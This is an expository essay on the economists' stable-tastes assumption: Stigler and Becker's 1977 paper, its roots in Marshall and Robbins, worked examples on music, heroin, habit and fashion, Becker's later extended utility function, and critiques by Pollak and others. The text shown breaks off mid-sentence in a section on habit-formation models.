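# The stable-tastes assumption in economics and in AI preference learning

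## Why one change in behaviour has several possible explanations

The stable-tastes assumption is a rule in economics for explaining changes in behaviour. An economist who follows it looks for the cause in prices, incomes, information or accumulated skill, rather than in a change in what people want. The Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker gave the rule its best-known statement in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), and economists and philosophers have argued about it ever since. Designers of AI systems that infer what people want from their choices also need a way to interpret changes in behaviour.

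A woman listened to 9 hours of live music a month last year and listens to 18 hours a month this year. Last year she paid £4 an hour, or £36 a month. The price may since have fallen to £2, so that the same £36 buys twice as much. Or a pay rise may let her spend £72 a month at the old price. She may have found out that a hall near her home puts on the kind of concert she has always enjoyed. She may have become a better listener, through a class or through last year's concerts, and so get more out of each evening. Or she may now care more about music relative to everything else in her life.

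Each of these explanations is consistent with the 18 hours. A researcher could check ticket prices and payslips to see whether tickets got cheaper or her income rose. What she has learned, how well she listens and how much she cares about music are harder to determine, because nobody observes them directly and several of them may have changed together.

### Tastes, preferences and choices

Economists use the word utility to summarise what a person wants. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, a textbook from 1890, treated utility as the counterpart of desire. Since nobody can measure desire directly, he measured it by the price a person is willing to pay. A utility function now usually gives higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. If the woman prefers a concert to a film, the concert may score 2 and the film 1, or 200 and 100, because for most purposes only the order matters.

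A person's tastes are her ranking of the things she wants for their own sake, such as the enjoyment of music, good health or the respect of her friends. Her preferences are her ranking of the options on offer, such as a particular concert and a particular film. Her preferences can change while her tastes stay the same. When she hears that a pianist she admires is playing on Friday, she may switch from the film to the concert, though she values piano music exactly as much as before. Economists often write "preferences" for both, which causes confusion. When Becker (1976) assumed stable preferences in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, he meant tastes in the sense used here, a ranking of "fundamental aspects of life" such as health, prestige and sensual pleasure, and expressly not of oranges or cars.

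A cheaper ticket or a higher income changes what the woman can afford, but not her tastes or preferences. New information or new skill changes which evenings out she prefers, without changing her tastes. Her tastes have changed only if she has come to care more about music for its own sake.

A listener's budget is what she can afford. If she has £100 a month for evenings out and music costs £4 an hour, she can buy up to 25 hours, and each hour leaves £4 less for films and dinners. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026), which sets out to replace the textbook consumer, describes that consumer as having a fixed and complete ranking of bundles of goods and picking the highest-ranked bundle within the budget. Before anyone has looked at how a particular listener behaves, textbook theory already assumes that her ranking is fixed.

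Economists can't see a person's ranking, so they infer it from her choices. If the woman buys a concert ticket when she could have had a film ticket for the same money, she has revealed a preference for the concert. Paul Samuelson laid the basis of this method in 1938. *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics* (Ostapiuk, 2026) traces it to his wish to base the theory of consumer choice on what an outsider can observe.

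Inferring a preference from a choice assumes that the chooser saw the situation correctly, as Jacobs (2016) points out in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of how economists have dealt with unstable preferences. If the woman wrongly believed that the film had sold out, her choice of the concert doesn't show which she prefers. Comparing several choices raises another problem. Suppose she picks the concert in March and the film in May, at the same prices. Her preferences may have changed, or she may be choosing inconsistently. Testing whether her choices are consistent requires assuming that her preferences were stable, and vice versa, so, as Jacobs notes, economists can only test the two together.

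Human capital is the stock of education, skill and knowledge that makes a person more productive. People mostly associate it with earnings, but Becker (1992), in his Nobel lecture, also applied it to non-market situations. A woman who has learned to follow a fugue enjoys an hour of Bach more than she did before, much as a trained typist produces more pages in an hour. Stigler and Becker based their explanation of music listening on this idea.

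Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same choices in every situation under consideration. Suppose that an hour of music is worth the amount of appreciation it yields multiplied by how much the woman values each unit of appreciation. Last year her ninth hour yielded 10 units, which she valued at 40p each, so it was worth £4 to her, exactly what she paid. This year she behaves as if that hour were worth £8, and she buys eighteen hours, the last of which is worth £4 to her. Better listening could have raised the yield of the ninth hour to 20 units, or a stronger taste could have raised the value of a unit to 80p. Either change makes the hour worth £8, and if every other hour doubles in worth too, both explanations predict the same number of hours at any ticket price. We therefore cannot tell from her purchases which explanation is right, though a test of her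 ear might help.

### How economists came to take wants as given

Marshall thought that tastes could change. Under his law of diminishing utility, each further unit of a thing brings a person less benefit than the one before. He added that the law describes a person at one moment, with no time for character or tastes to change, a condition he thought others had left unstated. Without it, the law would have had obvious exceptions. The more good music a man hears, Marshall wrote, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he gave avarice, ambition, cleanliness and drunkenness as similar cases. Over time, "the man is not the same at the beginning as at the end". So Marshall could have accepted that the woman's extra 9 hours came from a new taste, but his law would not have covered her case.

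Marshall also distinguished between two kinds of increase in purchases. He listed how much tea an imaginary buyer would purchase at different prices, including 10 lb at 24 pence a pound and 12 lb at 19 pence. A buyer who goes from 10 lb to 12 lb because the price has dropped to 19 pence is still following the same list, but one who now buys 12 lb at 24 pence has a new list, and Marshall reserved the phrase "increase in demand" for that second case. A new list doesn't prove that the buyer's tastes have changed, though. Marshall drew up the list for a known price of coffee, and a failed coffee harvest would raise what people will pay for tea even if they like both drinks as much as before.

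Around 1900 economists began to cut their ties with psychology. Ostapiuk recounts that they had found no persuasive way to measure utility, so they fell back on rankings, which need no measurement. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) drew a boundary that many economists still recognise: economics studies "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses", and is neutral between the ends. Robbins imagined a preacher like the Florentine friar Savonarola turning a community of pleasure-seekers into ascetics. The rent of vineyards falls, the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises, and the economist's tools work as well as before. For Robbins, economists take people's valuations as "given data" and leave the question of why people value one thing above another to psychologists or perhaps physiologists.

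Ends can be given in this sense and still change. In Robbins's example, the pleasure-seekers change their ends completely after a sermon, and the economist records the new ends and works out the new rents without asking about the sermon. (Elsewhere in the book, Robbins describes scales of valuation as a way of exhibiting "certain permanent characteristics of man", which fits poorly with the conversion story.) Milton Friedman, another Chicago economist, used a stronger word when he wrote, in a passage that Jacobs quotes, that economic theory "proceeds largely to take wants as fixed". He defended this as a division of labour in which psychologists explain how wants form and economists trace what follows from any given set of them. This defence concerns only who should do which work, so Friedman could have made it while believing that wants change all the time.

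Economists also had a practical reason to assume stable tastes. Firms make goods months or years before anyone buys them, and Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, observed that organising production so far ahead "implies stability in the character of the wants themselves". McPherson (1984) makes the related point that economists can use people's past responses to prices and incomes to predict their future ones only if tastes stay the same. McPherson also sees a drawback in the assumption. Marshall, Thorstein Veblen and Knight had all thought hard about the nature of wants, and Knight had even suggested that what people really want is "more and better wants". By treating wants as given, later economists could avoid such questions, including the awkward one of how to judge a society that helps to create the wants it satisfies.

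### Two readings of a maxim

The Latin maxim *de gustibus non est disputandum* means there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker opened their paper with two interpretations of it.

On the usual view, tastes are not open to argument. A critic may tell a man that he is satisfying his desires inefficiently, but must take the desires themselves as given. If the man has a taste for arson, the state can punish him, but nobody can persuade him out of it. An economist who has traced the woman's 18 hours to a change in taste has therefore finished, and leaves the change itself to whoever studies tastes. Stigler and Becker listed psychologists, anthropologists, phrenologists and sociobiologists as candidates, each with a question mark.

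Stigler and Becker read the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes as a claim that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". In their view, people don't argue over tastes for the same reason they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. An economist who accepts this never settles on a change in taste as the explanation for a change in behaviour. If a woman changes how often she goes to concerts, but neither ticket prices nor her income has moved, the economist looks for less visible prices, such as how much time it takes her to get a given amount of enjoyment from music.

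That sentence about tastes contains two separate claims, one about whether tastes last and one about whether people share them. A person could keep the same tastes for life without sharing them with her neighbour, and the woman's extra hours bear only on whether tastes last. The word "capriciously" allows for tastes that change slowly and predictably, although the explanations later in the paper hold tastes constant.

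Even so, assuming stable tastes goes well beyond taking wants as given. Robbins's economist could report that the pleasure-seekers had acquired new ends, but an economist who follows Stigler and Becker has to look for something else that changed.

### Fact, definition or convention

It is less clear what kind of statement the stable-tastes assumption is. It could be a factual claim about people. In that case, the woman either does or does not rank the enjoyment of music against everything else just as she did last year, even if nobody can find out which. Stigler and Becker described their thesis this way when they called it "an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic", and said this was why it could not be proved directly.

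The stable-tastes assumption could also be a definition, and Jacobs shows how easily it becomes one. People want ice cream in July and winter boots in January, even when prices and incomes are unchanged. If the economist counts the season among the things that satisfaction depends on, the ranking stays the same all year. A complicated enough ranking can fit any sequence of choices in this way. If the economist can't find a suitable factor, they can suppose that an unobserved one has changed, and Jacobs suggests the human capital in the 1977 paper as a prime example. Jacobs concludes that, strictly speaking, whether preferences are stable is "a matter of definition". If so, no observation could refute the assumption. Ostapiuk illustrates the difference by comparing the claim that Lake Baikal is the deepest lake in the world, which someone can check, with the claim that the angles of a quadrangle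 add up to 360 degrees, which no survey of quadrangles could overturn.

The assumption could also be a convention, a rule for choosing between explanations that fit the observed choices equally well. Someone who adopts it as a convention, rather than as a definition, accepts that "she now cares more about music" is a meaningful rival explanation but sets it aside because doing so tends to produce better economics. Such a rule can be useful or useless, but not true or false. Several passages support this reading. Stigler and Becker wrote that the choice between the two views of taste must rest on "their comparative analytical productivities", and they set out to show that one may "usefully treat" tastes as stable. A year earlier, Becker had given a similar reason, that the assumption stops an analyst from inventing a shift in preferences whenever a prediction fails.

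When people pass up what looks like a profitable opportunity, an economist following Becker supposes that some hidden cost made it unprofitable. Becker admitted that this completes the theory in an "almost tautological" way, making it close to true by definition. He compared it to supposing unobserved uses of energy in order to preserve the law of conservation of energy. He cared whether the completed theory was useful, and he thought its predictions showed that it was. Ostapiuk is more critical of the same assumptions, calling them a "hard core", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for commitments that researchers shield from refutation. Ostapiuk judges Becker's programme to be degenerating because it has become tautological. Which of the three Stigler and Becker proposed is still open to argument, partly because their wording supports more than one.

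## The case for treating tastes as fixed

Stigler and Becker complained that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom". Once economists have seen what happened, they can always suppose a change in taste of the right size and direction. An economist could say that the woman went from 9 hours of music a month to 18 because she came to like music more. If she had cut back to 4 hours, the same economist could have said that she came to like it less. If ticket prices had fallen and she had cut back anyway, a large enough loss of interest would have explained that too.

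An economist who explains a change in behaviour by a change in price has less freedom than one who cites a change in tastes. According to the law of demand, people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper and less when it gets more expensive, provided their real income stays the same. Anyone who claims that music has become cheaper for the woman is therefore wrong if she consumes less of it. Stigler and Becker wanted to trace all changes in behaviour to prices and incomes because the law of demand limits what such explanations can account for.

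Appeals to taste also tend to end an inquiry early. One puzzle that Stigler and Becker listed is why so few Jews farm. One could answer that Jews have little taste for farming, and stop there. Reuben Kessel suggested instead that people who have repeatedly had to flee persecution do better to invest in business skills and education, which they can take with them, than in land. Kessel may have been wrong, but a historian could test this by looking at other groups who have often had to flee.

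Stigler and Becker thought direct proof impossible, so they offered what they called "proof by accomplishment". They admitted that anyone could list things their approach had not explained, such as inflation or the rarity of polygyny in the modern era, and that a reader given answers to these would soon list a dozen more. So they picked four kinds of behaviour that people often attribute to changing or unreasoned tastes: addiction, habit, the response to advertising, and fashion. In each case they tried to show that assuming stable tastes could explain the behaviour and also led to new predictions, which are a harder test because they can fail.

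### Households that produce what they want

The method rests on a theory of the household that Becker had published in 1965. In that theory, people combine the goods they buy with their own time to make the things they actually want, whereas in the textbook theory they get utility directly from the goods. *The Essence of Becker* (Febrero and Schwartz 1995) gives the example of sleep, which people make from a bed, a house, some hours and perhaps soft music or a pill, and can't buy directly. Stigler and Becker called these home-made things "commodities," though most people use that word for goods like wheat or copper.

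The first step in the model is to write the household's utility as a function of its commodities:

U = U(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₘ)

Z₁ might be music appreciation, Z₂ health and Z₃ a good dinner. The utility function over these commodities represents the household's tastes, and Stigler and Becker assumed that this function stays the same.

The second step is to describe how the household makes each commodity:

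Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, human capital, other inputs)

Human capital matters because two people can get very different results from the same goods and hours. In *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, Dabbs (2021) notes that a stove, ingredients and an evening are enough to produce a home-cooked meal, but whether it is delicious depends on the cook's skill, which may have come from parents, cookbooks or trial and error. Dabbs also imagines two people who enjoy skiing equally, one healthy and the other in poor health. The healthy one will probably ski more, and an observer who looked only at how often they skied would wrongly conclude that they had different tastes.

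The third step is to work out what a unit of each commodity costs. Since music appreciation has no market price, Stigler and Becker used its shadow price, the cost of producing one more unit:

shadow price = (goods per unit × their prices) + (hours per unit × the value of an hour)

Suppose a concert ticket costs the woman £4 an hour and she could have earned £12 in that hour. An hour of music then costs her £16, or £1.60 per unit if she gets 10 units of appreciation from it. Free tickets would lower the cost per unit to £1.20. A rise in her wage to £16 an hour would increase it to £2, so a pay rise would make her richer but also make listening more expensive. If she learned to get 20 units from an hour, at the original wage and ticket price, the cost per unit would fall to 80p without a change in any price that an outsider could look up. Stigler and Becker had such cases in mind when they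 urged economists to look for the "subtle forms" that prices take.

People can turn time into money by working, so Becker combined the two in "full income", the most a household could earn if it used all its time and other resources for earning. With 400 waking hours a month, a wage of £12 an hour and £200 a month from savings, the woman's full income is £5,000 a month. She receives less money than that because she spends some of those hours on sleep-ins, dinners and concerts. In the model, she buys these at their shadow prices, and the total comes to £5,000.

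This accounting works only under certain conditions. Heckman (2014), in *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker*, explains that Becker assumed constant returns, so that doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and ruled out joint production, where the same goods or hours produce two commodities at once. An evening at a concert with a friend breaks the second condition, because it provides both music and company, and nobody can say how much of the £16 an hour went on each. Economists after Becker, including Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter in 1975, worked out what happens when these conditions fail. The idea that skill changes what people get from their time still holds, but each commodity may no longer have a single, well-defined price.

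### Getting better at music

Stigler and Becker's first case was Marshall's music lover. They accepted that hearing good music makes people want more of it, but denied that their taste changes. In their account, education and past appreciation of music build up consumption capital, a stock of skill and experience that makes later listening more rewarding. Appreciation depends on this stock and on the hours spent on music. As the stock grows, each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce, so the person consumes more of it. They called this a "beneficial addiction", using "addiction" in a much broader sense than the medical one.

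A better listener can get the same enjoyment in less time, so she might listen more or less than before. This depends on the elasticity of her demand for appreciation, which measures how strongly her consumption of it responds to the time it takes. If that time falls by 1%, she consumes about 2% more appreciation with an elasticity of 2, and so listens more, but only about 0.5% more with an elasticity of 0.5, and so listens less.

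If we ignore the value of her time and any thought of the future, an hour costs only the £4 ticket. We also assume, slightly differently from the earlier example, that every hour yields the same amount of appreciation and that an extra unit is worth less to her the more she already has. Last year she listened for 9 hours and got 10 units from each, or 90 units at 40p apiece. Over the year her skill doubles, so she now gets 20 units an hour and the price of a unit falls to 20p. If her elasticity is 2 at every price, halving the price multiplies her consumption by 2², or 4, to 360 units, which takes 18 hours. She therefore listens for twice as long as last year, though her tastes haven't changed.

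If her elasticity had been 0.5, halving the price would have multiplied her consumption by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. She would have wanted about 127 units, which she could have gotten in under six and a half hours with her new skill. She would have enjoyed more music than before while going to fewer concerts. Improved skill can therefore explain her extra hours only if her demand is elastic, meaning that its elasticity is greater than 1.

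In the model, education adds directly to the stock of music capital. Stigler and Becker thought it probably also helped people learn more from each hour of listening. They used these effects to explain why educated people consume more good music, which they jokingly defined as "music that educated people like". Someone who attributed the difference to taste would have to explain why schooling changes what people want, or leave the difference unexplained.

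### Why heroin use grows

Heroin works the other way round in the model. The user produces the commodity, euphoria, from heroin, and past euphoria reduces the stock of "euphoric capital". As the stock runs down, a dose produces less euphoria, so each unit of euphoria costs more. If euphoria keeps getting more expensive, why do users take more heroin?

Suppose a man takes 10 doses of heroin a month and gets 10 units of euphoria from each, or 100 units in all. His stock then halves, so a dose yields only 5 units and the price of a unit doubles. If his elasticity is 0.5, the doubled price divides his consumption of euphoria by 1.41, to about 71 units. Getting those units now takes about 14 doses, so his heroin use rises by about 41% even though his euphoria falls by about 29%. A man with an elasticity of 2 would instead cut his euphoria to 25 units, which takes 5 doses, and would gradually give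 up the drug.

| Change in the stock | Elasticity | Price of a unit | Appreciation or euphoria | Hours or doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2 | halves | × 4 | × 2 |
| Doubles | 0.5 | halves | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| Halves | 2 | doubles | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |
| Halves | 0.5 | doubles | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |

The observed hours or doses rise with exposure in only two of the four cases. One is when skill grows and demand is elastic, as with the music lover. The other is when the stock shrinks and demand is inelastic, as with the heroin user.

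Stigler and Becker concluded from this that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas most people think that addiction comes first and makes users pay whatever the drug costs. In their account, the user's demand for euphoria was inelastic all along, so he kept trying to get nearly as much of it when his stock fell, and his heroin use grew as a result. Likewise, someone gets hooked on tennis because their demand for it is elastic.

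Stigler and Becker thought this made the theory testable. If people use more of something the longer they have used it, an economist can measure how they respond to prices to judge what kind of addiction it is. A strong response suggests that the addiction is beneficial, and a weak one suggests that it is harmful. Taxes should also affect the two kinds of addiction differently. If a tax doubled the price of concerts, the woman with an elasticity of 2 would cut her hours by 75% and spend half as much. If it doubled the price of heroin, the man would cut his doses by only 29% and spend 41% more. They concluded that taxing a harmful addiction, or imprisoning dealers, mainly takes resources away from addicts and does little to reduce their use.

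This is a good example of what they meant by a productive assumption, since "he developed a taste for heroin" implies nothing about taxes. It's less convincing as a causal explanation. The worked example gives the man the same elasticity before and after he starts using heroin. More generally, assuming fixed tastes rules out the possibility that heroin makes people want euphoria more desperately. So the model shows that use can grow without such a change, but it can't show that the usual view of addiction is wrong.

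### Thinking ahead

The examples so far leave out the future, but Stigler and Becker's consumers plan their whole lives. When the woman listens to music today, she also becomes a better listener for later, and Stigler and Becker subtracted this benefit from the price. If a unit of appreciation costs her 40p now but will save her 5p in future listening costs, its true price is 35p. The saving is larger for the young, who have more years to use what they learn, and it shrinks to nothing at the end of life. Young people therefore have a reason to listen to more music than they would for enjoyment alone, and the theory predicts that they get hooked on it more readily than older people. In old age a person has less reason to keep up a large stock of skill, so it may decline.

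For heroin the future effect adds to the price, because using it today means that the same euphoria takes more heroin later. A person who foresees this will use less when young, and may never start. Stigler and Becker concluded that a person who foresees all this and takes heroin anyway is better off than he would be if someone stopped him. They thought a treatment that weakened the harmful effect, perhaps methadone, would leave him better off still. By "harmful" they meant only that past use lowers the stock, not that the user has made a mistake. Their conclusion about stopping him depends entirely on his foresight, which they assumed. Becker and Kevin Murphy later developed this forward-looking part of the theory in a 1988 model of rational addiction.

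### Habit and age

Economists had long conceded that custom and tradition limit how far their theories apply. Stigler and Becker quoted John Stuart Mill, who thought that rulers follow the habits and maxims of their community even against their own interests. They replied that when people do the same thing year after year in the same circumstances, this doesn't prove that custom is the cause, because self-interest would lead to the same behavior. It is harder to explain why people carry on as before when prices or incomes change.

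Their answer was that making decisions costs something. People have to gather information and work out what it means for them, and for small or temporary changes the effort often isn't worth it. They worked through the case of a shopper who buys the same thing regularly. She can compare sellers before every purchase, or find a good one and keep going back, paying a little more as her information gets out of date. The best number of purchases to make between searches is roughly

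r = √(2C / δp)

where C is the cost of a search, p is the lowest price it finds, and δ is the rate at which the price she pays creeps up after each purchase. Suppose that a weekly shop costs £50, that comparing supermarkets takes £4 worth of her time, and that the price creeps up by 1% a week. Then r is the square root of 8 divided by 0.5, which is 4. If she searches every fourth week, her shopping costs about £51.75 a week, including the search. If she searched every week, it would cost £54. To her neighbours she may look like a creature of habit, but she saves £2.25 a week by it. If prices started creeping up by 4% a week, she would search every second week, so the formula also predicts when her habit will weaken.

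Skills and knowledge make behaviour stable in the same way. When a change looks temporary, people have little reason to abandon what they know and learn something else. Even when a change is permanent, learning takes time, which may be why buyers often respond little to a new price at first.

Stigler and Becker used the same reasoning to explain why the young adapt faster than the old when, for example, a country industrialises. Suppose that learning the new ways of living takes £3,000 worth of effort and brings in £200 a year. Ignoring interest, someone with forty years ahead of her would gain £8,000, so the effort is well worth it. Someone with five years left would gain only £1,000, and her skills suited to the old ways would lose their value. The two could have identical tastes and still make opposite choices, so we don't need the usual explanation that the young are more easily seduced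 by novelty.

This explanation does well by Stigler and Becker's own standard. If people resist new practices as they age because of the effort of learning and the loss of old skills, they should resist most when a practice takes a long time to learn or makes a valuable skill useless, and much less when it is easy to pick up, whereas if age simply made them set in their ways, they should resist all new things about equally.

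### Fashion as a contest

Stigler and Becker explained fashions, such as those for the bustle and the ouija board, by a steady desire for social distinction and a constant change in the goods that provide it. Fashion looks like the clearest case of changing tastes, and the sociologist Herbert Blumer, whom they quoted, held that tastes grow out of experience and can later "decay and disintegrate". In Stigler and Becker's account, a fashionable person shows that she can spot early what others will later approve of, and owning a particular coat no longer shows this once everyone has one. They admitted that choosing things because they are new sounds circular, and compared it to a race, in which runners go round a track without wanting to get anywhere.

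To make this precise, they wrote a person's distinction as the sum of two parts:

R = D + h

D comes from the person's social environment and h from their own efforts, which include fashionable clothes, gifts to approved charities and a prestigious job. Suppose a man has 100 units of distinction, 80 from his environment and 20 from his own efforts. After a pay rise he wants 105. His environment hasn't changed, so his own efforts have to rise from 20 to 25. A 5% increase in the distinction he wants therefore requires a 25% increase in his own efforts. Stigler and Becker used this to explain why fashion behaves like a luxury, with spending on it rising steeply as people get richer.

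Other people's efforts also matter, because distinction is largely relative. If the man's neighbours get pay rises too and buy new clothes, the distinction he gets from his environment may drop from 80 to 75, so he needs 30 units of his own effort to reach 105. Stigler and Becker therefore expected a person to spend more on fashion when everyone's income rises than when only his own does. They also expected people in rich countries to give more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if both had the same tastes.

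The theory predicts what kinds of goods become fashionable. People must be able to see them, so there are fashions in cars but not in pistons. They should also wear out fairly soon, since following fashion in long-lasting goods is expensive. Stigler and Becker noted that fashion affects furniture more than houses. People can also follow fashion by spending time, for instance by reading the latest books. Stigler and Becker expected that in a couple where the husband earned a lot, the wife would be the one who kept up with new books.

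Stigler and Becker called these comments tentative. Their explanation may predict how much people spend on keeping up, and on what kinds of goods, but it doesn't explain why bustles are in fashion one year and straight skirts another. Blumer's account at least addressed how a particular style takes hold. They treated advertising similarly, as changing what buyers believe they will get from a product, not their tastes.

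### No preference for the present

Taken strictly, the stable-tastes assumption rules out time preference, a consequence few economists would accept. Time preference means caring less about a pleasure the further off it is, as people seem to do. Suppose that in 1977 a woman values a pleasure 10% less for each year she must wait. A concert in 1984 matters to her about 48% as much as the same concert today. By 1983 it matters 90% as much as a concert that year. The 1984 concert has risen in value relative to an immediate one, although its price and her income are the same. Stigler and Becker regarded this as a change in taste, and said that applying stable preferences consistently implies no time preference. People could still save to earn interest, but they would not value a pleasure less merely because it came later.

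Stigler and Becker added that they knew of no significant behaviour that time preference had helped to explain. Their argument for excluding it is one of the weaker ones in the paper. The woman values a concert in 1985 at 90% of one in 1984, whether she compares them in 1977 or in 1984. Someone who discounts the future at a steady rate never changes how she weighs one date against another, so it is odd to call her tastes unstable. Stigler and Becker also broke their own rule by including a discount rate in their model of music, "for simplicity", though they concede in a footnote that it ought to be zero.

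### Becker's extended utility function

Becker later came to think the 1977 approach left too much out, and according to Dabbs, he conceded that tastes were too important to ignore. His Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (Becker, 1992), gives the example of a doctor who moved from India to America and still loves curry, having "acquired a strong taste for it" as a child. In 1977, Becker and Stigler would presumably have said the doctor had become skilled at enjoying curry.

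In the lecture Becker also treated the shaping of tastes as an investment. Parents who don't expect to leave an inheritance may worry about who will look after them in old age. They can't bind a child by contract, but they can raise one who will feel guilty about neglecting them. Becker predicted that if the state supports the elderly, parents will have less reason to instil guilt and loyalty, and families will drift apart emotionally. He now allowed tastes to change, but tried to explain the change by costs and benefits, as he would explain how much schooling people get.

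Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, turned this into a general theory based on two stocks. Altman (2018), in *Extending the theoretical lenses of behavioral economics through the sociological prisms*, quotes the definitions. Personal capital consists of the past consumption and other experiences that affect a person's utility now or later. Social capital is the influence of past actions by peers and others in the person's social network. People have less control over social capital because it depends largely on what their peers do. Both stocks shrink over time unless they are replenished. If a listener has a stock of 100, loses 10% of it in a year and adds 30 through new concerts, she starts the next year with 120.

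In the 1977 model, the stock of skill was an input to production, alongside tickets and time. In 1996 Becker put both stocks directly into what he called the extended utility function. Cserne (2019), in *The Uneasy Case for Parsimony in (Law and) Economics*, quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's summary, in which the utility of a present action depends on the person's own past actions, on how others have treated them, and on how other people are behaving now. In Altman's reading, the extended function is the same for everyone, and people behave differently because they have different stocks.

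For music, the change makes little difference. If appreciation equals skill multiplied by hours, a function that depends on appreciation already depends on skill and hours, and both versions predict the same 18 hours. Becker reprinted the 1977 paper as the book's second chapter, after a new opening chapter on preferences and values. The extension helps with influences that are hard to describe as skills. A teenager who starts smoking because his friends smoke hasn't become better at producing anything, and neither has a daughter who visits her mother out of guilt. Becker could now include peer pressure, parental influence, love and sympathy without describing them as changes in a household's technology.

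It's harder to say whether tastes are still fixed in this version. Pollak (2002) writes in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* that Becker's later work "rejects stable preferences", while Altman stresses that the extended function stays the same. They are describing different things. If the doctor had grown up in Norway, he might have cared much less for curry and wanted something else for its own sake, so his tastes in the ordinary sense depend on his past. Becker held fixed only the extended function, the rule by which a person's past and company determine their present tastes.

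Becker also gave up the division between what people want and what they can afford. He wrote that preferences and constraints no longer affect behaviour independently, because personal and social capital are "constraints that operate through preferences". The 1977 paper had largely relied on that division to limit the explanations an economist could give. There, more skill made an hour of listening more productive, which lowered the price of appreciation, and the economist could then use the law of demand to predict which way consumption would go. A stock that enters utility directly can make a person want more or less of something, and the economist has to decide which in each case, usually without being able to observe the stock. This brings back some of the freedom that Stigler and Becker had complained about. But Becker still had to describe how each stock builds up and wears away, and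 a taste that appeared overnight with no new experience or company behind it would count against the theory.

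## The case that tastes themselves change

Becker loosened the assumption of fixed tastes in 1996, after almost two decades of criticism. Some critics complained that the 1977 theory could explain anything. Others doubted its central shadow prices, or thought that economists could model a change in taste as rigorously as a change in price. Philosophers and economists have since built several such models.

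### Stocks that nobody can see

Stigler and Becker distrusted explanations based on taste because nobody can observe tastes, but consumption capital is also unobservable. Tyler Cowen made this criticism in a 1989 article, and Gene Callahan made it bluntly in a Mises Daily article that borrows the title of the 1977 paper. If a man preferred chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla now, most people would say that his tastes have changed. Under the 1977 theory, he has built up consumption capital that makes vanilla yield more. Callahan doubts that anyone who mentions a change in taste means to report a new estimate of the return on such capital.

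Callahan also asks why heroin users don't switch to music, if they supposedly have the same tastes as music lovers and heroin yields less with every dose while music yields more with every concert. If heroin is still the better choice, he asks, why don't music lovers take it up? Part of this puzzle has an answer. Callahan lumps all the commodities into one, which he calls "tractability", but the model treats euphoria and appreciation separately, and the value of another unit of either depends on how much of each a person already has. Someone with years of listening experience also gets more appreciation from an hour of music than someone who never learned to listen. Two people could therefore share a utility function and still make very different choices between heroin and music.

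His other, harder question is why only some people who try heroin have the inelastic demand that Stigler and Becker blamed for addiction, when most never become addicted. In their theory, two people with the same tastes, stocks, ages and prices must behave alike. If one stops and the other carries on, the economist must suppose that something differed, and can always attribute the difference to an unobserved stock.

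The household theory also rules out very little by itself. Suppose an hour of bought music always makes one unit of a commodity called "music", and every other good works the same way. Utility over commodities is then utility over goods, so the household theory allows any pattern of buying that the textbook theory allows. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls Becker's theory a "rearrangement" of the conventional one, which Becker admitted can be derived from his own. To predict more, an economist has to add a specific assumption about how households produce things, for example that skill grows with listening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the idea behind household production, since whether someone prefers wood or bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. But it calls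 the production functions "very difficult to determine".

Stigler and Becker relied on their proof by accomplishment and counted all existing successful economic theory towards it. Sometimes a price does explain what looks like a difference in tastes. Suppose two couples have the same income, but one has small children and pays a babysitter £20 for every evening out. Choosing a £40 dinner over a £20 one doubles the cost of the childless couple's evening, but raises the cost of the parents' evening by only half, from £40 to £60. If the parents go out less often but to better restaurants, these prices could explain it without assuming that children give people a taste for fine food.

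In this case, the economist can check the babysitter's fee. The argument that the success of economics as a whole supports stable tastes is less convincing. Most economic theory only requires tastes to stay the same while the economist is studying them, as Marshall's law of diminishing utility did, so its success is weak evidence that they stay the same for a lifetime.

### Prices that depend on tastes

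The 1977 argument works only if shadow prices can explain behaviour the way market prices do. A concert ticket costs the same whatever the buyer thinks of music, so its price can explain her behaviour without reference to her tastes. Pollak and Wachter showed that a shadow price depends on tastes when either of Becker's two conditions, constant returns to scale and no joint production, fails.

Without constant returns, the cost of the next unit of appreciation depends on how many units a person produces. Suppose a listener gets 10 units from each of her first five hours in a month and then tires, so that later hours yield only 8. At £16 an hour, the next unit costs £1.60 for someone who listens for four hours and £2 for a keener listener who listens for twelve, so being keener raises the price a listener faces.

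Joint production is a more serious problem. An hour at a concert with a friend costs £16 and yields 10 units of music and 10 of company. Suppose that two women have no other way to get either, and that each keeps going out until one more hour is worth exactly £16 to her. For the first, music accounts for £12 of that and company for £4, and for the second it is the reverse. The only possible price for a unit of music is what each woman would pay for it, which is £1.20 for the first and 40p for the second. They pay the same for tickets, earn the same wages and listen equally well, so only their tastes make these prices differ. If the first woman's tastes came to match the second's, her "price" of music would fall by two thirds. An economist who cited that fall to explain her behaviour would be citing a change in taste.

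A Chicago-school economist can still make a weaker claim. Ticket prices and wages don't depend on tastes, so the economist can relate the hours directly to them and leave out commodity prices. The economist can still predict that people will go to fewer concerts when ticket prices rise, but loses the argument used to explain the music lover, that better listening lowers the commodity price of appreciation and so leads to more of it. That argument is safest when a person gets little but music from the hour, such as when she listens at home alone.

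### Tastes with a history

Anyone who wants economists to study changes in taste has to answer the complaint that allowing such changes gives a theory endless degrees of freedom. One answer is to specify a rule by which past consumption determines present tastes. Pollak, who describes himself as one of Becker's most persistent critics, built and estimated such models of habit from 1970 onwards.

In a simple model of this kind, a woman feels that she needs half as many hours of music as she had last month. She buys those hours first and then spends a fifth of her remaining money on more music:

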